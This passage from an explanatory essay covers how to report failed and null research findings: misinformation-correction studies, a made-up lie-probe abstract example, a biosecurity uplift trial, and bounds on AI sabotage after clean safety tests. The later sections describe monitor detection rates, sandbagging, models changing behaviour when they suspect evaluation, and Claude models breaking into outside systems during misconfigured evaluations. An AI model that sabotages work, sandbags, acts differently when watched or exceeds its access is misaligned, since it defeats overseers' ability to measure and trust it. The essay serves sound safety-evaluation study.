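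A week and a month later, corrections with both details had left belief in the false headlines about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the next best version had. People were also more likely to remember that there had been a correction, which seems to be what keeps belief down. When people forgot the correction, belief returned to its starting level. In a few cases it rose higher, but only after corrections that gave one detail without the other. People who forget may differ in other ways from people who remember, so this is weak evidence that the corrections did harm. Corrections with both details also took longer to read, which may explain some of their advantage.

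A fifth of a standard deviation is a modest gain, but it takes no extra work, because a report that explains what went wrong usually mentions both the claim and the truth.

### The order of claim and correction

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, ran four experiments on whether a correction should begin with the myth or the fact. In one, more than 1,000 students on an online course about climate science watched lectures in both orders. Their knowledge rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the order made no difference. The students already knew a lot, so there was little room for either order to produce a larger gain.

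The other experiments produced a couple of differences, in opposite directions. Among 588 Americans, those who read the fact first estimated on average that 89% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while those who read the myth first estimated 77%. The correction had put the figure at 97%. But this was one question, and the groups did not differ on the general measure of climate beliefs. In an experiment with 197 students, who answered one or three weeks later, putting the myth first worked slightly better. Leaving out the myth did about as well as putting the fact first on the question about climate scientists (88%), but it did no better than putting the myth first on the other measures.

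That last experiment also shows that the format of a correction makes little difference, and that even a badly arranged correction is much better than none. The largest difference between formats was 0.02 on a measure of how much of the variation in belief a factor accounts for. The figure was 0.28 when the researchers included a group that saw no correction.

The "truth sandwich" is a popular compromise in which the writer states the truth, then the false claim, then the truth again. *Debunking nutrition myths* (König, 2023) found that it reduced agreement with a range of myths about food. But almost any correction does this, so the sandwich needs to be compared with another correction. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) compared it with stating the myth first and the facts afterwards, in two experiments with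 1,046 people in total. The sandwich did no better, as the researchers had predicted before they collected the data.

A truth sandwich may improve the writer's reputation. *Beyond Belief Correction* (2024), an experiment with 752 Dutch participants, found that people who read one thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions and were the least reluctant to read further fact-checks. However, the paper suggests that the classic format may be preferable for correcting beliefs.

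Timing seems to matter more than order within a correction. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people true and false headlines. A tag saying "true" or "false" appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after it, and a control group saw no tags. Everyone rated the headlines again a week later. Tags shown after the headline reduced misjudgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before it had no consistent effect. The researchers think a tag works like feedback on a test, which people remember better once they have committed to an answer.

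This is weak support for telling readers about a failed finding in the order it happened. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. The rest of the benefit came from people recognising true headlines. Tags shown first were also at a disadvantage, because participants saw the word "false" on a separate screen before they knew what was false. And the tags shown afterwards appeared within moments, before participants could have stopped reading.

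In Hey and colleagues' experiment on the polluted river, by contrast, readers discounted an unreliable accuser only if they knew about the unreliability before they read the accusation. The two results are compatible if what matters is that readers see the claim and the reason to doubt it close together. A single sentence can give both, for example by saying that a method that seemed to work was picking up something else.

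### Who issues the correction

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, asked whether readers care more about a corrector's honesty or expertise. In their first experiment, 53 students read news stories in which someone retracted a claim, such as that a mining company had polluted a river. The students' reliance on the claim, scored from 0 to 10, was 5.3 when nobody retracted it, 5.0 to 5.2 when an untrustworthy person did, and 4.3 to 4.6 when a trustworthy person did. The person's expertise made no detectable difference.

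The second experiment, with 68 students, did not replicate this. None of the retractions reduced reliance, which was 5.2 after a trustworthy retraction, 5.9 after an untrustworthy one, 4.9 after no retraction, and 3.1 among students who never saw the claim. Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking participants to rate the credibility of every message made them unusually sceptical. *Vaccination against misinformation* also reports that trustworthy correctors did no better than expert ones. But Hey and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that a credible corrector does help. Trust probably matters somewhat, but these experiments don't establish how much.

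According to earlier research that Ecker and Antonio discuss, people who doubt a retraction mainly suspect a cover-up, not an honest mistake. This is a much bigger problem for a company that withdraws a finding that its own model is dangerous than for academics who withdraw their own exciting result, since the academics have nothing obvious to gain. The company can't do much about its motives, but it can publish the data and the check that led to the withdrawal, so that readers don't have to rely as much on its word. The retractions that Ecker and Antonio tested gave no supporting reasons, and the researchers think this is partly why they had so little effect.

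### One failed finding, three abstracts

Suppose a team wants to know when a chat model is lying, so it trains a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property from a network's internal activity. The probe has an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The team then notices that the lies in its data are longer than the honest answers. When it compares lies and honest answers of the same length, the AUROC drops to 0.54.

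The team could write its abstract in the order of discovery:

> Knowing when a language model is lying would make it safer to use. We trained a linear probe on a chat model's internal activity, and it separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.91. It did almost as well on topics not in its training data, which suggests that the model has a general representation of lying. However, the lies in our data were longer than the honest answers. On answers matched for length, the AUROC was 0.54.

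A reader who stops after three sentences of the abstract will think the team has built a lie detector. The rest of the abstract reports that the score fell, but never takes back the suggestion that the model has a general representation of lying. Readers have to work out for themselves that the lies on new topics were probably longer too, so the probe's success on them was no evidence of such a representation. People also tend to keep believing this kind of explanation after the evidence for it is gone, as Greitemeyer's participants did with the claimed link between height and helpfulness.

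The team could instead put the verdict first, along with the cause of the false lead:

> A linear probe that seemed to detect lying in a chat model was mostly detecting long answers. Its AUROC was 0.91 on our first test, but the lies in that test were longer than the honest answers, and answer length alone scored 0.90. On 500 answers matched for length, the probe scored 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.59), where 0.5 is chance. We tried only one kind of probe on one model, so other probes may still work, as may this kind on other models. We recommend matching lies and honest answers for length before testing a lie detector.

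The first sentence identifies the failed claim and replaces it, because that approach worked best for Kan and colleagues. Someone who remembers only that sentence will still remember something true. The score for length alone matters because without it the replacement claim would be a guess. The main risk is that a hurried reader will conclude that no probe can detect lying, so the abstract states how limited the team's tests were.

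The last option is to report only the null:

> We tested whether a linear probe could detect lying from a chat model's internal activity, and found no evidence that it could. On 500 answers matched for length, its AUROC was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.59), which is not significantly better than chance.

Every sentence here is true, and a newcomer won't form a false belief. But someone who heard about the 0.91 at a workshop can't tell that this is the same probe. They may conclude that two studies disagree and settle on something in between. The abstract also gives other teams no warning, so a team that doesn't think to match for length may well get 0.91 too and publish it.

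Even if nobody outside the team has heard about the 0.91, mentioning it in the abstract is worth the small risk of spreading a false claim, because it warns other teams. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite several attempts to find harm from repeating myths in corrections, including one with people who had not met the myth before, and such harm has not appeared consistently.

No experiment described here compared abstracts like these. Participants nearly always saw the whole correction, so the results don't show how much authors gain by moving the verdict to the top. The reason to move it is simply that some people read only the beginning.

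### Telling the story in order

Telling readers what happened in the order it happened shows them how a competent team came to believe something false, and they may recognise the same mistake in their own work. It also helps them judge the check, because they can see whether the team planned to match for length from the start or tried a dozen other controls first. Someone who tries enough controls will eventually find one that makes an unwelcome result go away. Readers can't tell which happened from a paper that gives only the final analysis. And if Brashier and colleagues are right about feedback, readers who have briefly believed in the probe may remember its failure better.

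The account of the mistake can go in the body of the paper, after an abstract and introduction that give the verdict. Readers lose little by knowing the verdict first, because they want to learn how the mistake happened, and the warning signs are easier to spot when they know the finding failed. A short section on how the team misled itself, listing the analyses in the order it ran them, would help both readers who want to avoid the error and readers who want to check the control.

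Telling a correction as a story doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) compared narrative corrections with plain ones and concluded that the narrative wasn't needed. In a report that refutes its own finding, most of the story is about the finding that failed, and people tend to remember stories about false claims longer than bare verdicts. If the team describes the evening when the probe first seemed to catch the model lying, readers may remember that instead of the correction.

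A talk is different because few people leave partway through. A speaker can show the 0.91, let the audience believe it for a minute, and then show what happens when the lengths match. The slides are riskier, since anyone who opens them later may see the first result without the second.

### Titles, headings and figures

Many people will see only the title, so it needs to state the result. "Detecting lies with linear probes" implies that the method works. "Can linear probes detect lies?" leaves readers to guess, and they may assume the paper was written because the answer was yes. "A probe for lying mostly detected answer length" is duller but states what the team found.

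Headings need the same care, because people skim them and quote from the sections beneath them. A reader who arrives from a search at a section headed "The probe detects lying on new topics" will not know that the claim fails four pages later. The heading "Before matching for length, the probe scores 0.91" is accurate wherever someone starts reading.

Figures are the part of a report most often seen out of context, because people copy them into posts and presentations without the captions. The scores of 0.91 and 0.54 should therefore be in one chart, with the verdict in its title. If 0.91 has a chart to itself, someone will eventually share that chart as evidence that the probe works.

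METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. It expected people to read this as proof that the tools were useless. METR explained in August 2025 that it had considered giving its main chart the paper's neutral title, but decided against it because the chart was likely to circulate alone, and people would supply their own conclusion if it didn't state one.

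METR then had to choose which conclusion to put there. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" was safer, because the developers' expectations were far from the measured result, whereas the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. METR's staff also thought the gap in expectations was more likely to hold in other settings. They chose "AI Slows Down Developers" as their starting point anyway, because the slowdown was a real measurement and deserved a clear statement. The slowdown also fitted poorly with METR's earlier work, which had shown AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. If researchers emphasise only the lesson they believe is right, any mistake in their general outlook carries over into the report.

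METR tried to prevent misreading by adding context to the title and subtitle, such as the developers' experience, the size of their projects, and the number of people and tasks in the study. It had learned to do this from the earlier work, which many readers took to cover all tasks when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The earlier paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places like the blog post.

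METR gives no measurements of whether the new wording reduced misunderstanding, so its example is a thoughtful precedent but not evidence that the approach works. The same reasoning applies to failed findings. If people already believe in a probe, they need to see that it failed, even if another part of the work, such as a new dataset of lies, may well be more useful. The team will be tempted to build its title around the dataset and mention the probe further down.

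METR also tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. It argues that if authors don't write the short versions, people with less context will. Language models now write many of them too, and a model or a journalist is less likely to drop a qualification that is in the same sentence as the number it qualifies. Authors should also state which conclusions still hold, since the models that Park and colleagues tested often dropped conclusions that were still correct after a withdrawal.

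A team can check its abstract in a few minutes by asking several models to summarise it in one sentence. If any summary gives the 0.91 without the 0.54, or describes the probe as detecting lies, the team should rewrite the abstract before publishing it.

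## What a null result rules out

Two of the abstracts for the failed lie detector give its score as 0.54 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.59. Readers can see from the interval that the probe is close to useless on answers of equal length. Without it, "not significantly better than chance" could also describe a fairly good probe that the team tested on too few answers.

The same applies to tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work, because a model that does could help someone make a virus. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models or the internet alone. Everyone worked on a set of tasks for eight weeks, and the main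 outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Nine people finished the core tasks. If the models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to be in either group, and four or more of them would be in the model group 75.9% of the time. That percentage is the P value, which people often misread as the probability that the models are useless.

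With nine finishers, the result would have been significant only if at least eight were in the model group. If the split had been seven to two, people with a model would have finished more than three times as often as people without one, but the result would still not have been significant (P = 0.09). Because the trial could miss an effect of that size, its null result can't show that the model had no effect.

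### What the confidence interval excludes

The observed difference is 5.2% − 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the trial were repeated, comes from the two completion rates and group sizes:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is unreliable when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a better one, which gives −9.9 to +6.9.

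A 95% confidence interval contains every effect that a test at the 5% level would not reject. If researchers ran many trials and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The chance that this particular interval contains it is not necessarily 95%, because that depends on what else is known. Values near −1.4 fit the data best, so the values in the interval are not all equally plausible. The interval also accounts only for random error. If participants were bad at getting useful answers out of the models, for example, it does not show what a more skilful user could have done.

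An interval is most useful when there is something to compare it with, and this trial has an unusually good comparison. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table compares the median forecasts, and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, with what happened:

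| | Internet alone | With a model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Result (95% interval) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The trial rules out every gain in the table when gains are measured in percentage points, including the 15 points implied by the median forecasts, but it rules out none of them when gains are measured as ratios. A doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, is compatible with the data on either scale.

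The two scales give different results because the tasks were harder than almost anyone expected. When only 7% of people succeed without help, a 15-point gain would more than triple the success rate. Low success rates leave little room for a large difference in points, but they also let one or two more successes change the ratio a lot.

The ratio of success rates with and without a model is probably a better guide to misuse than the gain in percentage points, which depends heavily on details such as the eight-week limit. People with more time might succeed more often both with and without a model. A report can therefore say that the models did not produce the 15-point gain forecasters expected, but it should not say that they can't double a novice's chances. The forecasters overestimated both how much the models would help and what novices can do alone. The trial measured novices' unaided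 ability fairly well, and that ability matters for biosecurity however much the models add.

### What recorded forecasts add

Parry and colleagues had the experts' predictions in writing, and most of the experts expected a different result. Without those forecasts, readers could easily dismiss this trial as having confirmed that beginners can't learn laboratory work from a chatbot, because people who know a result tend to think they expected it.

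The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. After learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change. A small change seems about right for a null result that excludes only large effects and concerns one of several routes to an outbreak.

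### The smallest effect of interest

Whether an interval of −9.9 to +6.9 is reassuring depends on how large a gain would matter. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest effect that would change a decision. Researchers should set it before they see the data, because otherwise they can choose one that their interval happens to exclude. No statistical method can determine it, because it depends on the stakes and the downsides of the alternatives.

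The 21.6 points in the trial's plan are the gain that Hong and colleagues thought likely, not the smallest effect of interest. A much smaller gain might matter, and the researchers point out that there is no agreement on how much help to novices counts as meaningful.

The forecasts suggest one way to choose the smallest effect of interest. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine that a later trial found 25% of novices succeeding with a model and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. An official who would act only if the risk doubled could set the smallest effect of interest at 20 points, and for that official the 2025 trial is reassuring. For another official who accepts the same data but would act on a gain of 5 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes both 0 and 5.

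### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is an effect large enough to matter. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 10 points, it works like this:

1. Before seeing the data, fix the margin. Effects between −10 and +10 points will count as too small to matter.
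2. Test the hypothesis that the models lower completion by 10 points or more. The observed difference is 8.6 points above −10, which is 2.26 standard errors, so P = 0.012.
3. Test the hypothesis that the models raise completion by 10 points or more. The observed difference is 11.4 points below +10, or 3.0 standard errors, so P = 0.001.
4. If both P values are below 0.05, conclude that the true effect lies inside the margin. If either is not, equivalence has not been shown.

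The trial passes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin gives the same answer as the two tests. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. Hong and colleagues' method gives an interval from −8.3 to +5.4 points, which fits within a margin of 10 points but not 5.

An equivalence test can support the claim that any effect is smaller than the margin. It can't show that the effect is zero, and a failed test doesn't show that the effect is large. Studies with very large samples often find effects that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

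In this trial, equivalence within 10 points means less than it seems to. Completion can't fall 10 points from 6.6%, so step 2 was close to a formality, and a rise of 10 points would mean two and a half times as many successes. The headline "AI models no better than the internet, equivalence test shows" would be defensible but very misleading. Someone worried only about misuse can skip step 2, but should set the margin as a ratio. The test then rules out a tripling (P = 0.01) but not a doubling (P = 0.07). All of these margins were chosen after the result was public, so these calculations illustrate the method but aren't a proper equivalence test.

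### Power calculated after the fact

Researchers who get a null result sometimes calculate the power their study had to detect the effect it observed. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the P value. A result at the threshold of significance always has an observed power of about 50%, and a less significant result has less. Every null result therefore looks underpowered by this measure, even one from an enormous study of something that has no effect. Here the observed power is about 2%, which reflects only that the model group did slightly worse in a test designed to detect a benefit.

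Hong and colleagues sensibly chose several effect sizes and calculated how often the trial would have detected each, given the completion rate in the internet group. It had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing (completions divided by failures) and 73% to detect a tripling. This low power explains why the trial settled so little. It was planned with 90% power, but the plan assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without a model. These power estimates are useful for planning the next trial, but readers judging this one can use the confidence interval, which already accounts for the small number of successes.

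### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour "no effect" over a particular alternative, whereas a confidence interval shows only which effects the data contradict. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's likelihood under one hypothesis to its likelihood under the other. If a hypothesis allows for a range of effects, the Bayes factor uses the average likelihood over that range.

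Given that nine people finished, the chance that exactly four were in the model group depends only on how much a model multiplies the odds of finishing. (When success is rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the rate.)

| If a model multiplies the odds by | Chance of this result | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 25.1% | |
| 1.4 | 18.6% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 2.7 (the median forecasts) | 5.3% | 4.7 |
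| 3 | 4.1% | 6.1 |

The result is 4.7 times as likely if the models have no effect as if the median forecasts were right about the odds. That is about as much evidence as a bare null result from a study with 80% power. The trial provides almost no evidence against a gain of 1.4 times. A reader who thinks the true multiplier is equally likely to be 1.4, 2 or 2.7 should average the chances of this result under each, which gives 11.5% and a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favor of no effect. If that reader was 50% confident that the models help at all, they should now be about 31% confident.

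The counts are also more informative than the verdict of "not significant". With 36% power, that verdict alone favours no effect over a doubling of the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The actual counts favour no effect by a factor of 2.4, because the model group did slightly worse, whereas "not significant" would also cover a small improvement.

Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect. But it depends on the alternative hypothesis, so an author can make a null look strong by comparing it with an implausibly large effect. A report that the Bayes factor favoured the null is therefore incomplete unless the author also specifies the alternative.

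### How much prominence secondary findings deserve

The paper's other results mildly suggest that AI models help. People with access to one did better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which estimated that access to an AI model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, so neither rules out that the AI models have no effect or slightly reduce success.

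There are two good reasons to report these results prominently. Nine successes are very little evidence, whereas the pooled analysis uses everyone's performance on every task. Also, a reader who sees only the null result may conclude that a real danger is absent.

But Hong and colleagues decided on the pooled analysis after they knew the completion rates were too low. They used a standard procedure to choose among four versions of the model, and all four gave broadly similar pooled effects, so it is less likely that they picked a version for its favorable result. The pooled analysis still deserves less trust than one they had committed to beforehand.

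The clearest individual result was on a cell-growing task, which 68.8% of people completed with a model and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned both analyses, but they did not adjust for testing four tasks. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. The second comparison also excludes people who dropped out, who may have done so for different reasons in the two groups. I would call this a promising lead, but Hong and colleagues state flatly in their discussion that the models improved performance on the task.

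The evidence on intermediate steps is easy to overrate. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people with a model than without one reached 21 of them. That would all but rule out chance if the steps were independent, but nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a small early lead carries over to every later step. An analysis that accounted for this dependence gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

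At least one of the steps was also scored generously. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original scoring counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials for one task. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to try something that could have worked.

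A secondary finding like this should be left out of the title and reported after the main result, with its interval and a note on whether the researchers planned the analysis. The paper's abstract follows this order, but it gives only a P value for the main result. Its one interval is for the pooled estimate, which the team had not planned, so a reader of the abstract can't tell how large the main effect might be.

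### How people worded the result

Hong and colleagues word the main result in at least three ways. In the abstract, they first say they "observed no significant difference", which is accurate. They then conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were "associated with a modest performance benefit". "Substantially" is fair if a substantial increase means 15 points, but not if it means a doubling, and the benefit is less certain than the wording implies. In the discussion section, they say simply that access to the models "did not improve completion". That is true of the 153 people in the study, but many readers will take it as a fact about the models.

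*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. It explains the uncertainty better than the abstract does, saying that one or two lucky participants could swing the result and that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect. However, near the top it reports no significant advantage on the core tasks and, in the next sentence, a "positive trend". The trend is in the intermediate steps. The model group did slightly worse on the core tasks, which a hurried reader would not realise. The summary also counts 16 of 17 steps in the models' favour, without explaining why the paper counts 21 of 22.

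One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, distinguishes between two findings. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants finished all the core tasks. The author adds that the trial may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. For example, two in five never uploaded an image.

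Outside commentators were less careful. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, correctly reports that the models did not significantly improve completion, but describes the 1.4 as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The 1.4 is the estimate for completing a typical task. Progress through steps was analyzed separately, and the post combines the two uncertain findings into one that sounds firmer. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives a secondary result but omits the 55% that people managed on their own. The title of Rodriguez and colleagues' article asks why the models didn't help, which treats the absence of an effect as established, although the article itself begins by correctly describing the result as no significant difference in overall success.

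Most of these writers had read the paper. Their mistakes come mainly from shortening it, and the paper has no short statement they could copy of what the trial ruled out.

### What the date of the models changes

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and participants got access to newer ones in its last weeks. The confidence interval applies to beginners with four hours of training in using those models, so it doesn't put an upper bound on what the models of late 2026 can do.

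Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave participants wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. A new trial might still find no benefit, because people with correct instructions can still fail at the bench. But the improvement weakens the argument that the null result came from the difficulty of learning manual skills from text and would therefore be likely to last. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected only slow change, with a median prediction that 7% of people with a model would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

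Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, which is the best protection against someone citing the result years later as a fact about AI in general. The date should also be in any sentence that people are likely to quote, along with the counts, the interval, an effect that the trial excluded and one that it did not:

In a randomised trial in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices (5.2%) completed the core laboratory tasks with the leading AI models of the time, and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did so with the internet alone. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9). This makes the 15-point gain implied by earlier forecasts unlikely, but the models may still have doubled the completion rate.

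## Reporting that a safety test found no dangerous behaviour

Suppose a team gives a model 300 coding tasks in which it could sabotage the work, and it never does. The observed rate is zero. The simple formula that worked poorly for the laboratory trial's small counts gives a standard error of zero too, since √(0 × 1 / 300) = 0. That would mean 300 tasks had proved that the model never sabotages anything, so the team needs another way to work out which rates of sabotage its result rules out.

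### The limit after zero events

If the model sabotages each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

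For 300 clean tasks the limit is 3/300, or 1%. (Software that computes an ordinary two-sided confidence interval will give 1.2%, because it allows only a 2.5% error on each side. Either is fine if the report states which one it uses.)

The 1% figure is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But that limit is high for a widely used model. If users gave it a million such tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 acts of sabotage a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

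### Allowing for cases the test misses

The calculation so far assumes that the team would have noticed any sabotage. If the test detects only a fraction s of cases, the chance of catching sabotage in a given task is p × s, and the same steps give a limit on p of about 3/(ns). With s = 0.2, the limit after 300 clean tasks rises from 1% to 5%, the same as after 60 clean tasks with perfect detection.

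| True rate of sabotage | Chance of 300 clean tasks, perfect detection | Chance of 300 clean tasks, 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | less than 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 94% |

Barring false alarms, a model that never sabotages always produces a clean result, so each chance in the table is also a likelihood ratio. With perfect detection, a clean result should divide the odds of a 1% sabotage rate, relative to no sabotage, by about 20. With 20% detection, it should reduce those odds by less than half. In both cases, a clean result is only weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

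A careful team can still have a detection rate of 20%, because the rate is the product of several others. Suppose a model sabotages half of the simulated tasks that it would sabotage if they were real, the team's logs capture 80% of what it does, and the monitor recognises half of the logged sabotage. Then s is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2.

### When more trials do not help

The formula treats the 300 tasks as independent. If the team ran ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. The upper limit is then about 26% of scenarios. A report should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

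The formula also gives an upper limit for the rate under test conditions, which may differ from the rate in use. A model might behave well in small invented codebases but badly in a large company's real one. Running the invented tasks three million times would give a tiny upper limit for those tasks but leave the rate in real use as uncertain as before. If the behaviour never appears under test conditions, s is zero and the test sets no limit, however large n is.

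Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it is narrow enough to go undetected. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and with less confidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, because the misalignment could appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

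### Positive controls

Teams can estimate s with a positive control, a case in which they know the behaviour is present. They might train a copy of the model to sabotage code and run it through the same tasks, or mix transcripts that contain sabotage into the ones a monitor reads. Adding transcripts tests only the monitor, whereas running the copy also tests whether the tasks give the model an opportunity to sabotage code. With either method, reviewers should not know which cases the team planted.

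If the monitor finds 8 of 40 planted cases, the best estimate of s is 20%, but with only 40 cases the 95% lower limit on s is about 10%. A cautious team would use the lower limit in the formula, which raises the upper limit on sabotage from 5% to 10%. Two 95% limits used together guarantee only 90% confidence. The report should give the 8 of 40 next to the 0 of 300, because readers can't interpret the second number without the first.

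The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified by hand, estimated how often it missed cases, and presented its counts of cheating as lower bounds. This is good practice, although cheating that people can spot is probably also easier than average for a monitor to spot. In December 2025, AISI also published an auditing game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. In an auditing game, one team typically prepares models with a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it, so the game is a positive control for the detection methods.

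Readers can apply the same arithmetic to the numbers in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), though its controls were real incidents, not planted ones. Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

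The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. It would also miss another four entirely about 8% of the time, so these numbers alone don't rule out several more undiscovered incidents. The known incidents were also very alike. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it began the larger scan. The scan's detection rate for a different sort of incident could be much lower. Readers can work this out because Anthropic reported what the scan found again as well as what it did not find.

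The first search missed the fourth incident because nobody had included the transcripts containing it. A positive control could easily have missed this gap, since test cases planted among the 141,000 transcripts would have shown only how well the search handled the transcripts it covered. Teams need to check separately that the logs they search are complete.

Planted behaviour also tends to be cruder than the behaviour researchers worry about. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour was not subtle. From this experience, the company concludes only that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in its ordinary models, which seems about right for a control of this kind.

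### Evaluation awareness

A copy trained to sabotage code will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, but a model that became misaligned by accident might avoid sabotage when it suspects one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, therefore gives a team a reason to think that s is lower than the positive controls suggest.

AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

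A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in audit transcripts, and that a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being in a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

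The imaginary team with 300 clean tasks could use these percentages to see how much is at stake:

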